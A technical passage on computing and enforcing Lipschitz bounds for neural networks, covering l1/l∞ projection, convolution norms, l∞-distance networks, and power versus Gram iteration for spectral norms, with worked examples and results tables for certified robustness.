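*Near-Linear Time Projection onto the ℓ1,∞ Ball* (2023) limits the sum of the columns' largest absolute values. Despite the similar name, this ℓ1,∞ norm is neither the l1 nor the l∞ operator norm. No row's absolute sum can exceed it, so the projection also limits the l∞ operator norm, but often far too strictly. For example, the 1,000×1,000 identity matrix has an l∞ operator norm of 1 and an ℓ1,∞ norm of 1,000.

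### Projection compared with rescaling

A developer can also rescale the whole matrix, as Gouk and colleagues do, or only the rows or columns that exceed the limit. With a limit of 3, the example matrix changes as follows:

| Norm | Method | New matrix | Frobenius distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Projection | [[3, 0], [1, 2]] | 4.24 |
| l∞ | Rescaling the second row | [[3, 0], [1.333, 1.667]] | 4.27 |
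| l∞ | Rescaling the whole matrix | [[1, 0], [1.333, 1.667]] | 4.71 |
| l1 | Projection | [[1, 0], [2, 3]] | 3.46 |
| l1 | Rescaling each column | [[1.286, 0], [1.714, 3]] | 3.49 |
| l1 | Rescaling the whole matrix | [[1.286, 0], [1.714, 2.143]] | 4.04 |

Rescaling the whole matrix shrinks the first row from 3 to 1 even though it was within the limit. Over thousands of steps, this can keep shrinking every row except the largest, just as spectral rescaling keeps shrinking the smaller singular values. Rescaling one row at a time avoids the problem and moves the matrix only slightly further than projection does.

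The remaining difference is sparsity. Rescaling shrinks every weight in a row by the same percentage, while projection subtracts the same amount, τ, from each weight's magnitude and sets weights smaller than τ to zero. With a limit of 3, the row (4, 2, 1) becomes (2.5, 0.5, 0) under projection and (1.71, 0.86, 0.43) under rescaling. A weight at zero becomes nonzero again only if a later gradient step moves it by more than that step's τ.

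In a wide layer, the first projection can set most of the weights to zero. Suppose a row has 3,072 random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, a common starting scale. Their absolute values add up to about 44, and projecting the row to bring that sum down to 1 leaves about 150 weights nonzero. Rescaling the rows once before training instead keeps all the weights but shrinks them to about 1/44 of their size.

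Projection and rescaling are the same for some other limits on a row, such as Pethick's limit on each row's Euclidean length. Scaling a row that is too long down to that limit gives the nearest permitted row. This limits how far any one output can move for an input change of a given l2 length, so it does not replace an l∞ bound.

*L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (2025) parameterizes the weights so that they always satisfy the bound and never need correcting. To keep the sum of the absolute values of n weights within a limit a, it writes each weight as a/n times a free parameter between −1 and 1. (The paper also allows the weights to count unequally towards the sum.) This prevents any weight from using more than an equal share of the limit. With two weights and a limit of 3, neither can exceed 1.5, which rules out both (3, 0) and (1, 2). With ten weights, the permitted rows fill only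 0.04% of the volume of the l1 ball.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Let F_ij be the filter that connects input channel j to output channel i, and let ‖F_ij‖₁ be the sum of its absolute weights. Gouk and colleagues derive both norms of the layer from these sums:

l∞ norm = max over i of Σ_j ‖F_ij‖₁

l1 norm = max over j of Σ_i ‖F_ij‖₁

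Each row of the layer's full matrix corresponds to one output pixel and contains every weight leading to that pixel's channel i once, so the absolute values in the row sum to Σ_j ‖F_ij‖₁. Each column corresponds to one input pixel. As the filters slide across the image, every weight that reads from that pixel's channel j is applied to it once, so the absolute values in the column sum to Σ_i ‖F_ij‖₁.

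The derivation assumes that the filters move one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), that they wrap around at the edges, and that the image is at least as large as the filter. Other settings can change the result:

- Zero padding removes some weights from the sums near the border. Both formulas remain exact if some output pixel and some input pixel still meet every weight. For 3×3 filters with one pixel of padding, any image of at least 3×3 is large enough.
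- Without padding, the l∞ formula is exact, but 3×3 filters need an image of at least 5×5 for the l1 formula to be exact. In a 4×4 image, each input pixel meets at most four of the nine weights, so the formula gives only an upper bound.
- With a stride above 1, each output pixel still uses a whole filter, but each input pixel meets only some of the weights. The l1 formula is then usually only an upper bound.
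- Padding that copies or reflects pixels near the edge can make the l1 formula too low, because one input pixel then counts more than once. The l∞ formula still gives an upper bound.

Suppose a layer has one input channel, one output channel and the 2×2 filter [[3, 0], [4, 5]]. With a stride of 1 and wrap-around edges, the l1 and l∞ norms are both 12. With a stride of 2, the l∞ norm is still 12, but each input pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so the l1 norm is 5.

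Projection works directly on the filters. To bound the l∞ norm, the program collects all the weights that lead to one output channel into a vector and projects it onto the l1 ball. To bound the l1 norm, it does the same with the weights applied to one input channel. This preserves the filters' size, which clipping singular values usually does not.

### Accuracy with l1 and l∞ limits

Gouk and colleagues used the same rescaling loop for all three norms. The table gives test accuracy in percent from their 2018 preprint. All the wide residual networks (WRN) have batch normalization.

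| Dataset and network | No limit | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 88.39 | 88.94 | 88.98 | 88.33 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 with batch normalization | 90.45 | 92.05 | 93.25 | 92.79 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | 95.33 | 95.71 | 95.64 | 95.40 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 56.14 | 57.82 | 57.51 | 58.09 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 with batch normalization | 64.17 | 69.32 | 70.19 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | 78.30 | 78.67 | 78.98 | 79.06 |
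| SVHN, VGG | 96.95 | 97.13 | 96.59 | 96.69 |
| SVHN, VGG with batch normalization | 96.90 | 97.97 | 98.03 | 97.91 |
| SVHN, WRN-16-4 | 97.92 | 98.06 | 97.88 | 97.94 |

They conclude that the l2 limit consistently performs best on natural images. The table supports this for VGG networks with batch normalization, where l2 comes first on all three datasets. In the other six rows, l2 comes first only once, and the three norms are within 0.7 points of each other.

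For tabular data, they prefer l∞. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on ten datasets with numeric features. Batch normalization combined with an l∞ limit had the highest average accuracy on seven of the ten. The gain was largest on the vowel dataset, where the combination reached 90.86%, compared with 86.21% for batch normalization alone and 82.27% for neither method.

This combination had the best average rank of the 15 methods compared, at 2.6. Batch normalization alone was second at 5.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without batch normalization, the l∞ limit significantly raised accuracy on two datasets and significantly lowered it on two others.

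The tabular experiments used loose l∞ limits. They ranged from 2 to 20 per layer, so the product of the three weight matrices' norms could reach 8 under the tightest limit and 8,000 under the loosest. The results show that l∞ limits can improve accuracy, but not that networks stay accurate under limits tight enough for useful certificates.

### What a tight l∞ product bound rules out

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show that tight l∞ limits prevent ReLU networks from computing even simple functions. Their example is the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has the rows (1) and (−1), with an l∞ norm of 1, and the second has the row (1, 1), with a norm of 2. Multiplying the two norms gives a bound of 2 on the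 Lipschitz constant, twice its true value.

They prove that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a product bound below 2. The proof gives each function of one variable a score equal to the total change in its slope plus the absolute values of its slopes at the far left and far right. A line of slope 1 has a score of 2, and |x| has a score of 4. ReLU never raises the score, and a linear layer with l∞ norm c multiplies it by at most c. A network with a product bound of k therefore computes a function with a score of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2 to represent |x|.

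This also explains why networks with a limit of 1 per layer could not fit a sine curve, a failure that Gouk and colleagues attributed to the training process. The sine's score between −5 and 5 is about 7.1, so a close fit needs an l∞ product bound of at least about 3.6, which no optimizer could have reached with each layer's l∞ norm limited to 1.

Huster and colleagues extend the result to l2 by claiming that the spectral norm never exceeds the l∞ norm. That claim is false, since a matrix with the single column (1, 1) has an l∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. ReLU networks with l2 limits also cannot compute |x|, but this follows from a separate proof in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*.

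They also trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product of the layer norms. With one hidden layer of 500 units, the penalty increased the certified radii, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy and eventually stopped helping. The l∞ penalty was hard to optimize in deeper networks.

The distances between images would allow much larger radii. In l∞ distance, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.98 away for 95% of MNIST images and at least 0.392 away for 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Some function could therefore classify those images correctly with radii of half those distances, 0.49 and 0.196, though it might do badly on new images.

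Other bounds can be tighter than the product bound. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adds the products. If the first layer is W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] and the output weights are (1, 1), this path norm is 12, which is the true l∞ constant, while the product bound is 18. But for |x|, the path norm is still 2. Huster and colleagues describe a method that checks every combination of active and inactive ReLUs across two layers and gives the exact value of 1 for |x|. It too becomes very loose for functions that go up and down many times.

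Changing the activation does not solve the problem if the new activation still acts on one number at a time. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves this with datasets whose inputs have d coordinates, each 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in l∞, so a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can classify them all with a certified radius of 1/2. For some of these datasets, no network with elementwise activations and layers whose l∞ operator norms are at most 1 can achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d) on every input.

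The logical OR, which is 1 if any input is 1, shows the difficulty. If a neuron's absolute weights add up to 1 and are equal across d inputs, each is only 1/d, so switching on one input barely changes the neuron's output. The theorem shows that adding layers does not help. For inputs the size of a 784-pixel MNIST image, the largest possible radius would be 0.0006. This is a worst case, and real images may allow a larger radius.

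### Sorting instead of ReLU

An activation can avoid this limit by comparing several numbers. The maximum of two numbers never changes by more than the larger of their two changes, so it has an l∞ constant of 1. GroupSort, the activation in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, sorts small groups of numbers. Its most practical version, MaxMin, sorts pairs. A MaxMin network can compute |x| as the larger of x and −x, with a product bound of 1. The paper proves that GroupSort networks with l∞ limits can approximate any function with an l∞ constant of 1 on a bounded set of inputs.

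The paper tests l∞ limits on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The loss uses a margin equal to the Lipschitz bound times a target of 0.1 or 0.3. The table gives error rates in percent, with and without PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps.

| Training | No attack | l∞ attack of 0.1 | l∞ attack of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ReLU | 1.6 | 100 | 100 |
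| l∞ limit, target 0.1, ReLU | 6.2 | 89.7 | 100 |
| l∞ limit, target 0.1, MaxMin | 1.9 | 44.4 | 99.8 |
| l∞ limit, target 0.3, ReLU | 16.9 | 70.3 | 100 |
| l∞ limit, target 0.3, MaxMin | 5.3 | 24.4 | 77.7 |
| Training on attacks of 0.1 | 1.02 | 17.9 | 100 |

MaxMin does much better than ReLU under the same limits. Training on attacks gives fewer errors at 0.1 but fails completely at 0.3.

The paper's rule for turning margins into certificates overstates robustness. It treats a network with Lipschitz bound K as robust to changes of size ε if the margin exceeds Kε/2, but with the factor of 2 for l∞, the margin has to exceed 2Kε. For the example matrix at (1, 1), the rule certifies a radius of 1.33, although the decision boundary is only 1 away. The paper's plot of guaranteed accuracy uses a threshold of Kε, which is still too low by a factor of 2.

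*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* reports certified accuracy of 79.0% for MaxMin networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, but only 2.0% at 0.3. It attributes the low figure to too little depth. Each MaxMin layer compares only pairs, so finding the largest of 784 inputs takes more than ten layers, while earlier MaxMin networks had at most four. Sorting larger groups reduces the number of layers needed but makes training harder. In a separate MNIST test with l∞ limits, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* reports error rates of 4.88% when each layer sorted all its units and 2.28% with MaxMin.

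### l∞-distance networks

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

y = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

By the triangle inequality, changing x by δ changes its l∞ distance from w by at most ‖δ‖∞. Every neuron therefore has an l∞ Lipschitz constant of 1, and so do the layer and the whole network. This holds for any w, so the weights need no limit, projection or rescaling. One evaluation of the network gives the margin, and half the margin is a valid l∞ radius.

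This works only with the l∞ norm. If the neurons computed Euclidean distance, each output could change by up to ‖δ‖₂, so the change across all m outputs could have a Euclidean norm as large as √m · ‖δ‖₂.

A distance neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs directly, unlike a weighted sum. If every entry of w is −c, with c large enough, the largest entry of |x − w| is the largest input plus c, and a bias of −c cancels the c. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that two layers of such neurons can represent any function of inputs that are all 0 or 1.

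These networks are hard to train because only the coordinate furthest from w affects a neuron's output, so each gradient reaches very few weights. The original method therefore starts with lp distances, which depend on all the coordinates, and gradually increases p. According to a summary by appliedAI, a German AI organization, this left most training examples short of the margin set by the loss. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) improved the results by combining a clipped version of the original loss with scaled cross-entropy. The final network has to use the l∞ distance because the guarantee does not hold for any finite p.

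On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the original l∞-distance network had a certified accuracy of 92.64%, compared with 2.0% for MaxMin. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the improved training raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 56.80% to 54.30%.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* combines distances and sorting in a design called SortNet. Each neuron shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum, where each weight is a fixed factor ρ times the one before. If ρ is zero, only the largest value counts, and the neuron is an l∞-distance neuron. To avoid sorting during training, SortNet drops each input at random with probability ρ and takes the largest of the remaining values, which equals the weighted sum on average.

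SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The improvement was larger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a radius of 1/255, l∞-distance networks with the improved training reached 11.04% certified accuracy, while the larger of two SortNets with an ordinary two-layer network on top reached 18.18%. The ordinary layers have no l∞ limit, so their part of the certificate comes from interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit can take.

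## Computing an upper bound on each trained layer

The largest row sum of absolute weights gives a trained layer's l∞ norm, and the largest column sum gives its l1 norm. However, the developer has to compute the spectral norm again after training, using a method that never underestimates it.

### Why power iteration underestimates

Power iteration starts with a vector x, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWx, and returns ‖Wx‖/‖x‖. The spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so the returned value cannot exceed it after any number of rounds.

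For W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] and a starting vector of (1, 0), power iteration estimates the norm as 5 before the first round and 6.672 after it. The true norm is about 6.708, so dividing W by 6.672 leaves a norm of 1.0055 instead of 1.

The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Each round multiplies the part of x along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the error in the estimate eventually shrinks by a factor of about (σ₂/σ₁)⁴ per round. In the example this factor is 1/81. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, each round removes only 4% of the error, and halving it takes about 17 rounds.

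The estimate can also stop changing while it is still too low. If x starts at (1, −1), the example matrix gives WᵀWx = (5, −5), which points in the same direction, so the estimate stays at 2.236, a third of the true norm. A random start almost never lies exactly in such a direction, but it can be close enough that the estimate stays near a smaller singular value for many rounds before it rises.

### Simple bounds for dense layers

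The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm, because its square is the sum of the squares of all the singular values. For the example matrix, the Frobenius norm is √50 ≈ 7.071.

The l1 and l∞ operator norms give another bound:

‖W‖₂ ≤ √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞).

The bound holds because ‖W‖₂² is an eigenvalue of WᵀW, and no eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds any of its operator norms. The l1 norm of WᵀW is at most ‖Wᵀ‖₁‖W‖₁, and ‖Wᵀ‖₁ equals ‖W‖∞ because transposing a matrix turns its rows into columns. In the example, the bound is √(7 · 9) ≈ 7.94.

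Both bounds take a single pass over the weights, but they can be very loose for wide layers. A 1,000×1,000 matrix of independent standard normal numbers has a spectral norm of about 63 and a Frobenius norm of about 1,000. For ten such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is about a trillion times the product of the spectral norms.

### Gram iteration

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, tighten the Frobenius bound by repeatedly replacing a matrix G with its Gram matrix GᵀG, whose singular values are the squares of those of G. Each squaring makes the largest singular value more dominant, so the Frobenius norm gets closer to the spectral norm. After t steps, taking the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

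For the example matrix, WᵀW = [[25, 20], [20, 25]] has a Frobenius norm of 45.28, whose square root is 6.729. Another round gives [[1025, 1000], [1000, 1025]], with a Frobenius norm of 2,025.15, whose fourth root is 6.7083. The two methods approach the true norm of 6.70820 from opposite sides:

| Rounds | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00000 | 7.07107 |
| 1 | 6.67175 | 6.72881 |
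| 2 | 6.70775 | 6.70833 |
| 3 | 6.70820 | 6.70820 |

Without rescaling, the numbers soon become too large or too small for the computer. After six rounds, the entries for the example matrix would be around 10⁵³, while single precision stops near 10³⁸. Underflow is more dangerous. If a layer has a norm of 0.5, its entries after eight rounds would be around 10⁻⁷⁷, which single precision rounds to zero. The program would then report a norm of zero. Delattre and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm in every round and keeping track of the divisions:

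1. Start with G = W and r = 0.
2. Compute f, the Frobenius norm of G. Replace r with 2(r + ln f) and G with G/f.
3. Replace G with GᵀG.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until N rounds are complete.
5. Return ‖G‖_F^(1/2^N) · exp(r/2^N).

In the first round for the example matrix, f is 7.071, r becomes 3.912 and G becomes [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]]. The bound is √0.9055 · exp(1.956) = 6.729, as before. A program that omits the exponential factor would return 0.952.

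After N rounds, the exact result is

(σ₁^m + σ₂^m + …)^(1/m), with m = 2^(N+1).

This formula shows that the result is an upper bound and that, with n singular values, it is at most n^(1/m) times the true norm. For n = 1,000, the result after ten rounds is therefore at most 0.34% too high, whatever the weights are.

If σ₁ is clearly larger than σ₂, the error is far smaller, and the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each round. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, called this convergence quadratic. Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, corrected this to faster than linear but not quite quadratic.

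Gram iteration converges most slowly when a matrix's singular values are all equal, and Parseval penalties and Björck orthonormalization push layers toward this case. For a layer with 2,048 singular values of 1.01, three rounds of Gram iteration give a bound of 1.63. Applying the three rounds to the error matrix E = WᵀW − I instead, and using ‖W‖₂ ≤ √(1 + ‖E‖₂), lowers the bound to 1.016. The bound on ‖E‖₂ is still 61% too high, but ‖E‖₂ is only 0.02, so the error has little effect on the bound for the layer's norm.

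### Cost, and when to compute all the singular values

For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, a round of Gram iteration takes about a billion multiplications, compared with two million for a round of power iteration. The difference in running time is much smaller because graphics processors multiply large matrices very efficiently. Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000×1,000. The errors in the table are fractions of the true norm.

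| Method | Rounds | Average error | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −0.033 | 1.1 |
| Power iteration | 100 | −0.0014 | 10 |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 104 |
| Gram iteration | 10 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |
| Gram iteration | 12 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 |
| Full singular value decomposition | – | Reference | 1,470 |

Power iteration needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully. Random matrices are a hard test for it because their largest singular values lie close together. A trained layer with one dominant singular value would need fewer rounds, but the result would still be an underestimate.

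A full decomposition takes about 800 times as long as ten rounds of Gram iteration. That is too slow for every training step but practical once training ends, when fifty layers of this size would take a little over a minute. For dense layers, it is usually simplest to run the decomposition in double precision and multiply the largest singular value by 1 + 10⁻⁹ to allow for rounding error. Standard routines have a relative error of around 10⁻¹⁶ times a factor that grows modestly with the size of the matrix, so this allowance is generous for ordinary layers. Gram iteration needs a similar allowance because its proof assumes exact arithmetic. Developers who need a formal guarantee can use a verified certifier that accounts for every rounding error.

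### The reshaped kernel of a convolution

The full matrix of a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on 32×32 images would take 34 gigabytes in double precision. Many programs instead use the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel U, which has one row of weights for each output channel, but this is not the norm of the layer. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen single filters and found very different values every time.

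The norm of U does give a bound after multiplication by a known factor. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies U by a patch of k×k pixels. The squared length of the output is therefore at most ‖U‖₂² times the sum of the squared lengths of all the patches. With a stride of 1 and zero or wrap-around padding, each pixel appears in at most k² patches, so

‖layer‖₂ ≤ k · ‖U‖₂.

The factor is 3 for a 3×3 kernel, and no smaller factor works for every kernel. If all nine weights of a single filter are 1, the norm of U is 3. With wrap-around padding, the filter turns an image of all ones into an image of all nines, so the norm of the layer is 9. For a stride of s, the factor falls to k/s, rounded up.

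With the 2×2 filter [[3, 0], [4, 5]] and wrap-around padding, U is the row (3, 0, 4, 5), with a norm of 7.07. The bound is 14.14 and the true norm is 12. The mixed-norm bound is exact here, because the layer's l1 and l∞ norms are both 12. With a stride of 2, the patches do not overlap and the true norm is 7.07.

### The Fourier method for circular padding

Circular padding makes the filters wrap around at the edges of the image. In 2019, Sedghi, Gupta and Long introduced a method that computes the norm exactly in this case, without building the full matrix. It works because a circular convolution can mix the channels and change a wave's amplitude and phase, but not its frequency.

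For an n×n image, there are n² frequencies. At each one, the layer acts as a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel:

D(u, v) = Σ K(a, b) · exp(−2πi(au + bv)/n).

Here K(a, b) is the matrix of weights at position (a, b) in the kernel, and the sum runs over all k² positions. The waves are perpendicular to one another, so the layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among the matrices D(u, v).

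A program pads the kernel with zeros to n×n, applies a two-dimensional fast Fourier transform to each pair of channels, and computes the norm of the small matrix at each frequency. For the layer with 64 channels and 32×32 images, this means working with 1,024 matrices of 64 rows each instead of one matrix of 65,536 rows. Because the weights are real numbers, the norms at opposite frequencies are equal, so the program can skip about half of these matrices.

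For the filter [[3, 0], [4, 5]] on a 2×2 image, the small matrices are the single numbers 12, −6, 2 and 4. The norm is 12, the largest of their absolute values.

Sedghi and colleagues computed a full decomposition of each small matrix. Delattre and colleagues instead ran Gram iteration on all the matrices in parallel. They used the conjugate transpose instead of the transpose because the entries are complex.

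### Bounds for zero padding

Most image classifiers pad with zeros, and for these the circular norm at the same image size can be too low to be an upper bound. Delattre and colleagues report a layer in a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a circular norm of 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gave 4.41. Power iteration cannot overestimate the norm, so 4.39 is not a valid bound for the layer as the network uses it. They describe the circular values as always above the zero-padding reference, but this layer is an exception.

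The circular norm for a slightly larger image gives an upper bound for a layer with zero padding. If the layer adds p rows and columns of zeros on each side of an n×n image, the image can be placed in the corner of a square of side n + p, with zeros filling the rest. In a circular convolution on this square, the filters that wrap around reach only zeros, so the outputs include all those of the original layer. Neither adding zeros nor discarding outputs lengthens a vector, so the layer's norm cannot exceed the circular norm for side n + p. For a 3×3 kernel with one pixel of padding on 32×32 images, computing this bound takes 1,089 small matrices instead of 1,024.

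The bound also covers strides above 1, because a stride only discards outputs. It does not cover padding that copies or reflects pixels, which can increase the input's norm. With one pixel of such padding, a pixel near a corner can appear four times, so the bound needs an extra factor of 2.

Delattre and colleagues propose two other bounds in their 2024 paper. The first applies Gram iteration to the kernel itself. Each round convolves the kernel with itself and sums the results over the output channels, which gives the kernel of WᵀW without building W. After the last round, the bound is the appropriate root of the largest sum of absolute weights for any one channel. It holds for every image size, but a 3×3 kernel grows to 5×5 after one round and to 129×129 after six.

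The paper also gives a version with the Frobenius norm, but its formula wrongly multiplies by the original kernel width instead of the width after the last round. For a 3×3 filter of ones on a 32×32 image, the printed formula gives 7.55 after one round, while the true norm is 8.95. Using the width after that round, which is 5, gives 9.75.

The second bound multiplies the circular Gram bound by a correction factor. It also works with fewer frequencies than the image has pixels, which saves time for large images. After N rounds on a grid of n×n frequencies, the factor is

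(1 − α)^(−1/2^(N+1)), with α = 2^(N+1)(k − 1)/n.

For odd kernel widths, this α is twice the value printed in the paper and repeated in Delattre's thesis. The theorem used in the proof requires the larger value. The grid must be large enough to keep α below 1. With a 3×3 kernel, five rounds and n = 224, the factor is 1.013. With n = 32, five rounds are too many for the correction to apply, so the enlarged image is a better choice.

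### How the convolution bounds compare

Delattre and colleagues computed the norms of all 20 convolutions in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Their Fourier method with Gram iteration matched the exact circular norms to within 0.01. It took 1 to 2.4 milliseconds per layer, while full decompositions took 3 to 18 seconds. The circular values were within 1% of the power-iteration estimates for zero padding.

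Two alternatives are faster than the exact method. One, by Singla and Feizi, reshapes the kernel in four ways and uses the smallest of the four resulting bounds. The other, by Araujo and colleagues, is a closed-form formula that is accurate only for layers with a single input or output channel. The table shows the product bound that each method gives for two VGG networks, relative to a product of power-iteration estimates.

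| Method | VGG16 ratio | VGG16 time (s) | VGG19 ratio | VGG19 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, zero padding | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fourier with Gram iteration | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| Fourier with full decomposition | 1.14 | 525 | 1.16 | 639 |
| Smallest of four reshaped kernels | 23.9 | 0.47 | 30.6 | 0.53 |
| Closed formula | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 0.027 | 9.7 × 10⁹ | 0.030 |

VGG16 has 13 convolutions, so a ratio of 1.14 corresponds to about 1% per convolution. Part of this difference comes from the padding, and part may come from power iteration giving too low an estimate. With equal margins, the closed formula would make every certified radius billions of times smaller.

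The method with four reshaped kernels gives an upper bound in theory, but its usual implementation computes the four norms with power iteration, which can underestimate them. For one 1×1 convolution in the ResNet-18, it returned 2.03 instead of 2.05. Reshaping a 1×1 kernel does not change its norm, so the error must have come from power iteration.

In the 2024 paper, Delattre and colleagues tested zero-padded convolutional layers with random 3×3 filters and up to 32 channels. These layers were small enough to build the full matrix and compute its true norm. Gram iteration on the kernel was the most accurate method, while power iteration was still below the true norm after 100 rounds.

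### Batch normalization

After training, batch normalization maps each channel's input z to γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β, where μ and v are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant. If batch normalization directly follows a linear layer, the developer can fold it into that layer by multiplying each row of W by its channel's γ/√(v + ε) and adjusting the bias. The scores stay the same, apart from rounding.

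Folding batch normalization into the preceding layer often gives a smaller upper bound than multiplying the two layers' norms. Suppose batch normalization multiplies the two outputs of the example matrix by 2 and 0.5. The example matrix has norm 6.708 and batch normalization has norm 2, so their product is 13.4. The folded matrix is [[6, 0], [2, 2.5]], and its norm is 6.38.

The difference is especially large for a channel that is nearly constant. Its variance is close to zero, so with γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, batch normalization can multiply it by up to 316. If the channel is nearly constant because its weights are tiny, the folded row may still be small, but the separate bound would multiply the largest norm in the layer by 316.

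Folding batch normalization into a linear layer must use the final stored statistics and ε, because the network uses them for predictions. Some residual networks apply batch normalization right after adding two branches, where there may be no single linear layer to fold it into. The developer then has to include the largest |γ|/√(v + ε) as a separate factor. Delattre and colleagues note that people rarely include batch normalization when they compute a network's Lipschitz constant.

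### Residual blocks, pooling and dropout

For a residual block x + f(x), the bound is 1 plus the product of the bounds of the layers in f. If the shortcut contains a convolution, the convolution's norm replaces the 1. The bound for a network of several blocks is the product of the block bounds. For sixteen blocks, this is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 if each f has a bound of 1, and 1.1¹⁶ ≈ 4.6 if each f has a bound of 0.1.

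The appendix to Delattre and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a different rule, which adds the constant of f to the constant of the network before the block. This rule is wrong because it doesn't first multiply the constant of f by the constant of the earlier layers. If the earlier layers have a constant of 10 and f has a constant of 2, the correct bound is 10 · (1 + 2) = 30, but the appendix's rule gives 12. Gouk and colleagues give the correct rule.

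Average pooling can reduce the bound. Averaging a 7×7 image down to one number per channel has a spectral norm of 1/7, since the Euclidean norm of 49 equal numbers is seven times the size of their average. Leaving out this factor keeps the bound valid but makes the radii seven times smaller than necessary.

Preprocessing can have the opposite effect. If the program divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 before the first layer, the bound has to include a factor of 4 for the radius to apply to the original pixels. Subtracting a mean doesn't change distances, so it needs no factor.

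Dropout sets random activations to zero during training but not during prediction. In the original version, which Gouk and colleagues describe, the network multiplies activations during prediction by the probability of keeping them in training. With a probability of 0.5, this halves the layer's bound. Current libraries usually scale up the remaining activations during training instead, so dropout doesn't affect predictions and multiplies the bound by 1. A developer who isn't sure which version a program uses can safely use a factor of 1, which gives a valid upper bound for both.

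### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

An attention layer replaces each token, a vector that represents a piece of the input, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the standard version, the weights depend on dot products between tokens, so the size of one token affects how much the layer's output changes when another token changes.

Two tokens with one number each, a and b, are enough to show the problem. Suppose the layer uses the tokens themselves in its dot products and averages, without further weight matrices. The first output is

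(1 − w)a + wb, with w = 1/(1 + exp(a² − ab)).

At a = 0, the slope of this output with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4, which is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100. The slope grows without limit as b increases, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Limiting the weight matrices does not prevent this, because the growth comes from the tokens.

A bound can exist if something limits the size of the tokens. Pixel values have a fixed range, for example, so a developer could calculate the maximum size of the activations at each layer. But these limits grow from layer to layer, as they did in Newhouse and colleagues' transformers. Layer normalization also limits the size of the tokens, but it can multiply small differences by up to 316 if γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Unlike batch normalization, it computes its statistics from each new input, so the developer cannot fold it into a weight matrix.

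### Tests that can reveal a wrong bound

An error in the code can make a computed bound wrong even if the mathematics is right. Power iteration can catch some of these errors because it never overestimates a layer's norm. If it returns 1.1 for a layer whose computed bound is 1, the bound is wrong.

The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* describes another test, which measures the spread of a batch of images at each layer as the average squared distance of the layer's outputs from their mean. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot increase this number. If the layer maps the mean of its inputs to a point p, each output is no further from p than its input was from the input mean, and the average squared distance of the outputs from their own mean is never larger than from p. If a layer has a Lipschitz bound of B, the number can grow by a factor of at most B².

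Both tests revealed a problem in published code for ECO, a method meant to produce orthogonal convolutions. The spread increased between layers, and power iteration showed that the norms of individual layers were not 1. Passing these tests does not prove a bound, since a batch of ordinary images may not contain the changes that a layer amplifies most.

### The procedure in order

1. **Freeze the weights.** Finish any averaging, pruning or conversion to lower precision first. Conversion to the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, can change each weight by about 0.2%. Switch the network to evaluation mode so that its stored statistics no longer change.
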